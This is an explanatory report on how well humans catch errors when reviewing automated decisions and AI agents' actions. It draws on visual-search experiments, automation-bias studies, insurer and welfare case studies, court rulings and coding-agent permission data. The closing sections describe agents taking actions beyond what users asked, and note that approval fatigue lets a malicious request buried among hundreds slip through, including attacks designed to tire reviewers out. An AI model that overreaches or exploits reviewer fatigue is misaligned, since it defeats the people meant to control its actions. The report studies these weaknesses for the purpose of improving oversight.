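Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. When half the pictures contained a tool, Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections caught 90% of the tools and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the other pictures, which gives a d′ of 3.74 and a c of 0.59. When only 2% of the pictures contained a tool, the group caught 69% of the tools and raised false alarms on 0.06% of the other pictures, which gives a d′ of 3.73 and a c of 1.37. These figures are rough because they use group averages and rest on about half a dozen false alarms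 in each case. They suggest that people could tell tools from toys equally well in both cases but were much more reluctant to report a tool when tools were rare, although a habit of pressing "absent" would look the same in these figures.

The wider literature shows the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people required stronger evidence before reporting one, a criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

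Some of this shift is sensible. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should object only if the evidence is more typical of a defective item than a sound one by a factor of at least

((1 − q) ÷ q) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a missed defect)

Suppose missing a defect is as bad as objecting to a correct item. If half the items are defective, a reviewer should object when the evidence is more likely to come from a defective item than from a correct one. If only 2% are defective, the evidence should be at least 49 times as likely to come from a defective item, or about 5 times as likely if missing a defect is ten times worse than a false objection. A reviewer who becomes more reluctant to object as defects become rarer may therefore be behaving reasonably, as long as they account for how much worse one mistake is than the other.

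*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), suggests a less rational cause. Sixty people each did 1,420 searches online, and after a quarter of the searches the researchers asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers could randomly assign people to rare or common targets but could not control whether their minds wandered, so the evidence that mind wandering causes misses is weaker than the evidence that rarity does.

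Reviewers can also miss rare kinds of error even when errors overall are more common. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials from a game in which players screened luggage. Of 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. If 5% of an AI system's proposals are wrong for fifty different reasons, each kind of error is rare, and a reviewer may catch the familiar ones and miss nearly all the others.

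### Planted threats at the airport

Airports try to counter this by making threats seem less rare. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the inserted images raise the share of bags that seem to contain a threat, give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and let airports measure each screener's performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

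Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such planted items improve detection of real ones. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of displays. Students found 68.0% of the targets in an ordinary session. They found 75.6% when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets and told them afterwards where each target was. False alarms did not increase significantly.

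The improvement was narrow, though. In another experiment, with 160 students, some saw only one of the two letters in the planted displays. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. The reason, according to eye tracking, was that planted items made students look first at shapes that resembled the usual plant, without making them inspect more of the display. If an insurer always plants wrong dates in its AI system's summaries, its employees will probably get better at checking dates but not at noticing that the system ignored an email. They will then catch a larger share of the plants than of the real errors.

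*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted items did no better than having two people screen each breast image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version by Wolfe and colleagues, which used bursts of frequent targets, caught more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In a final experiment, Becker and colleagues found that planted items seemed to work by making targets appear more common. Feedback alone did not explain the gain, so an employer cannot get the same result just by telling reviewers how they did.

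### When a machine has already given an answer

Nobody suggests an answer in these search tasks, but a person overseeing an AI system usually sees its recommendation first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories after seeing a suggestion for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

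The fall in accuracy overstates the harm, because part of it reflects the help that correct suggestions gave. Inexperienced radiologists still rated about 20% of mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was right, so they rejected correct suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, in which wrong AI advice lowered the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals below what they achieved without advice.

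Wrong advice may mislead people whether or not it comes from a machine. In a further experiment, people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whatever the label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). If the source matters little, an officer's confident affidavit could influence a judge in much the same way.

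More recent experiments cover text, ratings and the actions of AI agents. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and put errors in four of the replies. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with the errors. Doctors sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, so in perhaps three cases out of ten they edited the draft but left the error in. An employer who counts edits as evidence of checking would overestimate how much the doctors checked. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) adds that the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements.

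*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, and caught more of the large errors (55%) than the small ones (29%). But they seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an AI agent through a scripted day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. They blocked 79% of attempts to announce the user's trip publicly but only 12% of phone calls to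 the airport to confirm the flight. Some may have wanted the calls, and excluding the calls, they blocked 68% of the actions that overreached.

| Who checked | What they checked | Items with an error | Errors caught | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | Suggested mammogram categories | 30% | 20–46% | 18–20% |
| 20 doctors | Drafted replies to patients | 22% | 25–35% | — |
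| Teaching experts | Ratings of teaching videos | 25% | 44% | 10% |
| 34 members of the public | An agent's actions | 39% | 60% | 6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The radiologists had to supply the right category as well as reject the wrong one, and the doctors edited drafts instead of accepting or refusing them. The share of errors in these experiments is also far higher than most reviewers would see at work.

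Suppose the teaching experts had checked 1,000 ratings, of which only 20 were wrong. At the rates they showed in the experiment, they would have objected to about nine of the wrong ratings and 98 of the correct ones, or 11 false objections for every good one. Few employers would tolerate that for long. If the experts became cautious enough to object to only 1% of correct ratings, and their sensitivity stayed the same (a d′ of 1.13), they would catch just 12% of the errors. The 12% figure is calculated from the bell-curve model, not measured in an experiment, but it shows how a reviewer with real ability could catch very few errors when most of the work is correct.

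### Overriding a machine without correcting it

Some experiments find the opposite of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups were more likely to reject correct AI advice than to accept incorrect advice.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest test with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already taken an arithmetic test or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

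The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to see advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to see advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. They told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, counted towards an applicant's grade.

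The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. On their own, they had slightly favoured women. They showed no preference when advised by the fair AI and discriminated against women when advised by the generic one. But they did not defer much to either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

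The AI's bias still affected the results in this experiment despite an override rate of 45%, which would look impressive in an audit. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals often overrode the AI to suit their own preferences, and in interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment measured patterns across groups, so readers cannot tell from it which individual choices were wrong. It shows that a person can refuse many recommendations without correcting the system's main fault.

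### Which remedies worked

Giving people more time has had disappointing results. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, although Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay reduced it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias is also mixed. These results support the Utah researchers' advice against a minimum review time.

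Reviewing fewer items did not clearly help either. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and sent only ten actions to each person, including all seven excessive ones. These 44 people had more time for each decision and took about 12 seconds instead of eight. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly less than the people who had to approve everything, though the difference could be due to chance.

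A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. For 114 of their 140 rules, they told the agent to ask each time. When it asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Yan assigned some later recruits straight to the third group, so assignment was not fully random. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, which is another reason not to rely on reviewers' own impressions.

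Explanations of AI output can help or harm human review. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier work in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI, but reduced it where checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased advice still made clinicians less accurate when it came with visual explanations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when the algorithm was explained to them. By contrast, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions. For the insurer, links to the source documents therefore seem more promising than a paragraph justifying each refusal.

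Having people decide before they see the machine's answer is better supported. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. It takes more work, since the person has to do the whole task, but it also leaves a record. An auditor can count how often someone changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which is a direct measure of automation bias.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work. Utah's software also makes refusing more work than approving, since it requires a reason only for refusals. An insurer could ask for a short reason for both decisions, or for neither.

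Feedback can make people worse at catching rare errors. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that an item was fine, which teaches people to expect no errors. In one task, matching unfamiliar faces, the effect appeared only with feedback. Judges hear little about how their warrants turn out, so laboratory results obtained with feedback may overstate how much the rarity of errors affects them. Feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them readier to object, but an employer who misled reviewers about their mistakes would soon lose their trust. Honest feedback that concentrates on missed errors might achieve some of the same benefit, though that needs testing.

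There is less evidence on accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Becker and colleagues mention one search experiment that comes close to testing this, in which filming participants improved detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses when targets were rare. Incentives may do more. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, although a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

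### From an eleven-minute test to years of reviewing

Experiments on paid online workers probably overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Three used experts doing work like their own and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. Judges and claims staff may therefore do better than the online workers did.

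Expertise helps only partly. Even the most experienced radiologists left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected, and professionals showed about the same low-prevalence effect as novices. Knowing the subject seems to help people reject a particular wrong answer, but not to stop them from expecting the next item to be fine.

Short sessions may also make people seem better at checking than they would be at work. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, and more than a third of what they saw was wrong, so they had little time to get bored and good reason to stay suspicious. A judge may handle thousands of mostly sound applications over a career. An experiment this short can't show whether Utah's longer-serving judges approve warrants faster because they are more skilled or because their attention has declined.

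Most of the low-prevalence experiments also involve pictures, whereas a judge reading an affidavit has to follow an argument and notice what is missing from it. The laboratory miss rates therefore cannot simply be applied to warrants or insurance claims. To measure its own reviewers' detection rate, an organisation has to plant realistic errors in their normal work, and enough of them that chance has little effect on the result.

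## What records and court rulings show about human review of automated decisions on people

Professional reviewers of automated decisions do this work for years, and their mistakes harm other people's finances or safety. Some systems already in use have left records of that work, but the records seldom show which decisions were wrong. The organisation that runs the system usually controls the records, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks, lawsuits and the occasional operator that gives researchers access.

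### 300,000 denials in about 100 hours

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") on bills for certain cheap tests and treatments. Software checks whether the diagnosis on the claim is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor employed by Cigna, called a medical director, to sign the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

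In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna records of these reviews, that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

In the first two months of 2022, one Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. If the total of 300,000 covers the same two months, these three signed more than four-fifths of the denials. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared such cases.

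Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed an expected time of four minutes for deciding whether to approve expensive care in advance, according to a later ProPublica report republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP. That is 200 times the average for PxDx, but some medical directors complained that this was still too short to do a good job.

The cost of a proper review probably explains the difference. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, its officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A review that cost a few hundred dollars would have wiped out that saving, so the scheme made financial sense only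 if the doctor did very little.

### What Cigna says its doctors did

Cigna (2023) said that the media had misrepresented PxDx and that the software was not "artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It seems to be a simple matching program. That makes little difference to the doctor, who still has to decide whether to accept its output.

In a separate fact sheet, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that patients treated by doctors in its network should not receive a bill after a denial, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says that 94% of claims in the process are paid automatically. No doctor looks at those claims, so the figure is not evidence of careful review. An auditor would need to know how often medical directors refuse to sign a denial the software proposes, and neither the fact sheet nor ProPublica's article gives that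 number.

Cigna gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing from a lawsuit over PxDx. The company said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

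Even if Cigna is right about the time, the doctor adds little in the process it describes. The software has already compared the codes with the policy, so a doctor who compares them again will catch only software errors. To judge whether a patient needed the test, the doctor has to open the patient's file, and former employees told ProPublica that medical directors did not.

Nick van Terheyden's claim shows what the codes can miss. His doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. The second Cigna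 doctor evidently knew something about van Terheyden's records, so information alone was not enough to correct the denial.

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals could reverse at most one denial in twenty, however many were wrong. In May 2023, the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate of successful appeals and suggested that patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). That concern is reasonable, but the success rate is probably higher than the error rate for all denials, because patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

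### Risk scores in Spain and job profiles in Poland

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk to women who report gender-based violence. A low score may lead to occasional discreet checks, while a woman with the highest score gets an alarm button. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

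Eticas, a foundation that audits automated systems, gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* and concludes that Spain is leaving the decision to an algorithm. Eticas may be right, but the 95% does not prove it. Like a judge's approval rate, it means little unless we know how many of the scores were wrong. The figure also dates from 2014, and practice may have changed since then.

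To find that out, researchers would need to know what happened to the women after each assessment. Spain's government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit several times since 2018, without result. It then examined the system from the outside as part of a project to reverse-engineer public algorithms. Eticas (2024) says it launched that project in 2021.

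According to an account of that audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raise scores even less often when they feel overworked. This fits the idea that disagreement takes time, although the people interviewed were not a representative sample. The account also describes a risk that officers without clear instructions on when to step in will give different scores to women in similar situations, so more overrides would not necessarily protect women better.

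Poland used a similar arrangement to ration help for unemployed people. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres sorted them into three profiles, and the profile determined what assistance they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a staff member interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored each piece of data from 0 to 8.

The interview limited what the clerk could take into account. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the questions sounded open but allowed only fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. If someone described an obstacle that wasn't on the list, the clerk had to pick the nearest answer or disagree with the profile afterwards. The system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

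A clerk could also influence the profile through the choice of answers, without overriding it. If clerks learned which answers led to which profile, a log of changed profiles might contain hardly any changes even though they were steering the results. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the Polish tool, makes the related point that systems of this kind can escape scrutiny because they look purely technical.

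Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify what data the job centres could collect for profiling. The government dropped the scheme the following year, but not because of how clerks reviewed its results.

### A faulty score on a child-abuse hotline

The best evidence that people can correct a machine's errors on the job comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. In the early version, a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child would be removed from home triggered a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could still approve not investigating.

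For part of that time, the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did. Most of the scoring errors were small. The study covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

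| What staff saw | Which cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" investigation | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | Those the tool should not have flagged | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | Those with a score that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The others | Around 30% |

Staff rejected 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, a real but modest difference. If we treat these as a detection rate and a false-refusal rate, the sensitivity (d′) is about 0.24, far below the 1.13 of the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos. The comparison is rough, partly because the 34% includes the mistaken flags. A flag was also counted as "mistaken" if the tool had miscalculated its own score, so some of those families may still have needed a visit.

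Staff did much better when the score was too low. They investigated those cases about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. The results of the investigations also supported their judgement. Among investigated cases in the 11-to-15 range, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, but to only 15% of the rest. The investigators never see the score, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), so they were not just agreeing with the tool.

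De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. The fault affected the score but not the underlying records, which staff could still open, and staff had also heard the call. They had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also didn't explain its score, and an explanation might have tempted them to skip the records. The study could not test these reasons separately.

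A less flattering explanation is that staff paid little attention to the score. They would still seem to correct it, because their own reading of the case would often be closer to the truth. They did not ignore it completely, since they investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. But staff could have produced these results without noticing that any particular score was wrong. They prevented some of the harm from the fault, but they did not get it fixed and apparently did not discover it, since De-Arteaga and colleagues say that staff might have done so if the tool had displayed its inputs.

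Estimates of the county's override rate vary by source. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply 34%. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61% of the automatic flags between December 2016 and November 2018, which implies 39%. The county's 2024 review cites an earlier study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter. These figures cover different periods and exclude different cases, so all of them may be correct, but an auditor who compared one county's 25% with another's 39% could mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in how often staff override the tool.

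In the 2024 review, the county concludes that staff have used the tool prudently. It has an interest in saying so, but it also reports that some screeners felt pressure to follow the score, some were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, and some felt that their feedback counted for little.

The tool has changed since the fault. For many of the highest scores, staff now see the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. Scores of 1 to 12 produce a "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven, and the default is then no investigation. The county says supervisors override these defaults "regularly" but gives no current rate. The low-risk default is more worrying, because staff did their best work in 2016 and 2017 on cases that the tool had scored too low. Newer staff have never done the job without the tool. The county's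 *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the tool as in use, so it would be worth repeating the 2020 study with recent decisions.

### How courts decide whether a person decided

In Europe, this question usually arises under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The article restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can avoid the restriction by showing that a person made the decision, so courts have to decide how much that person must do.

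In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees on a risk team had reviewed what its software flagged. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court did not. It found that Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, and it regarded their involvement as little more than symbolic. The ruling required Uber to produce evidence of what the employees contributed.

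In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions about borrowers, because the lender decided whether to grant a loan. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court considered what happened in practice, relying on a German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

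For an auditor, that finding is ambiguous in the same way as VioGén's 95%, because a lender might follow a score closely even after careful thought. The court asked the narrower question of what determined the result. It feared that borrowers would otherwise have no effective protection, since the agency could say the decision was the lender's, and the lender might not know how the score worked.

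The most recent of the three rulings concerns PxDx and rests on different law. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of a proposed class action against Cigna to continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The customers' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. Drozd held that reading the plans to let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with their plain language.

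California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even provide oversight of the algorithm. At this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the customers' allegations are true, so he did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was correct.

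Cigna says in the joint report that the court dismissed the customers' claim for unpaid benefits because they could not identify anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover the care. The court allowed the claim about the missing medical review to proceed. The customers may therefore win an order to change the process without proving that Cigna should have paid them. A defendant in Utah who shows that a judge barely read a warrant has no such remedy.

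The ruling also shows how hard it is for people to prove that a machine decided their case. Three of the six customers, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter and that these three had not received one. They suspected that Cigna did not always disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence of this.

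The dispute over the 1.2 seconds remains open. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

Each court looked at different evidence: who the reviewers were, how often the lender followed the score, and how long the doctors took. No court required proof that a reviewer had approved a wrong decision. This makes the rulings useful to people who cannot see the operator's files, but it also means a company could satisfy a court with qualified, unhurried reviewers who still miss most of the errors.

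### Why the hotline staff did better

The table compares the three systems with the most evidence on the four conditions for real review.

| | Cigna's doctors | Spanish police | Allegheny hotline staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Apparently too little when overworked | Over 80 decisions a day across the office |
| Information besides the machine's result | Codes and basic claim details | The woman's report | The call and the county's records |
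| Authority | Could decline to sign a denial | Could raise the score | Needed a supervisor to reject a "mandatory" flag |
| Independence | Cigna employed them and tracked their speed | Worked for the police | Worked for the county, and some felt pressure |

The hotline staff differed from the others most clearly in the information they had. Some of their evidence did not pass through the tool, so the tool's fault did not affect everything they relied on. They also seem to have kept using that evidence. The county's review cites a study of a similar tool in Colorado, which estimated that the tool cut the time spent on each report by only about 5%, so staff there had probably not replaced their own assessment with the score. The Allegheny screeners did not have more formal authority than the others. A Cigna doctor could apparently refuse to sign a denial without anyone's approval, while a screener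 needed a supervisor's approval to reject a high score.

Allegheny's override rate would have been hard to interpret without the fault, because frequent overrides did not remove the AI's bias in the European Commission's experiment. The fault introduced errors by accident, which let researchers check whether staff overrode the right cases. It also revealed a weakness that was not visible in the overall rate, which was that staff were much better at catching cases scored too low than at rejecting mistaken flags.

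Review time can also mislead an auditor who has not first established what the reviewer is supposed to decide. A second or so may be enough to confirm that two codes differ, and Cigna's average would not be alarming if the law and the insurance plan required only that. It is alarming because the doctor is supposed to judge whether a patient needed care.

None of these reviewers was independent of the organisation that ran the system. Utah's judges are more independent but usually have only the officer's affidavit to go on. The hotline staff were less independent but had more evidence, and they did better, although one county is too small a sample to show whether independence or evidence matters more.

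## What usage records show about human approval of AI agents' actions

People who approve an AI agent's actions are usually reviewing work they asked for. Any files the agent deletes by mistake are often their own, so they have more reason to pay attention than a doctor who signs denials for an insurer. But they may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Most of the published records concern coding agents, which write and run software.

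### How an agent asks permission

An agent works in small steps. To fix a bug, it may read some files, edit one, run a test and upload the result. The software around the agent allows some steps automatically, usually those that only read information. For others, it shows the user the proposed command and waits. The user can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind. A similar prompt can appear before an agent sends an email or buys something. Some systems also let the user change the proposed action, such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can hand an action back to a person who edits the details before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

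An approval prompt may not give the user enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Because the reports cover only accidents, they don't show how often users prevented one.

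### 97% of commands, 61% of plans

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither article explains the difference, which could come from better proposals, new users or less careful reading.

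Anthropic thinks that many users click "approve" by reflex because of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after too many prompts. The approval rate can't prove this, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is a better clue to whether they are paying attention. Some of those rejections must be requests for changes rather than catches of serious mistakes, but they show that users object when the question interests them.

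Users also do most of the planning themselves. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model classified the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When users have to approve each command, they are judging the part of the work they have mostly delegated.

The 97% also leaves out actions that users approved in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed certain commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

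OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users had let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command that began with "python". The article doesn't give the rate at which people approve commands by hand, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 97%.

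### One dangerous command

Anthropic has also measured how often people detect a dangerous command. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

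The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose may do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly get to their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

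The result also changes how we should read the 3% of prompts that users refuse. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, only about one refusal in 220 would stop a dangerous command. Users would refuse nearly all the others for some different reason, such as the agent's clumsy approach to the task.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission software distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach, and they warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Software that learned from such approvals could treat clicks made out of fatigue as consent.

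Asking for approval more often may therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of a person who reads five requests carefully but approves a malicious one buried among 300. Its results come from modelling, not from tests on people, but they fit the decline among Anthropic's testers. An attacker could also exploit this weakness, and the Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

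### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

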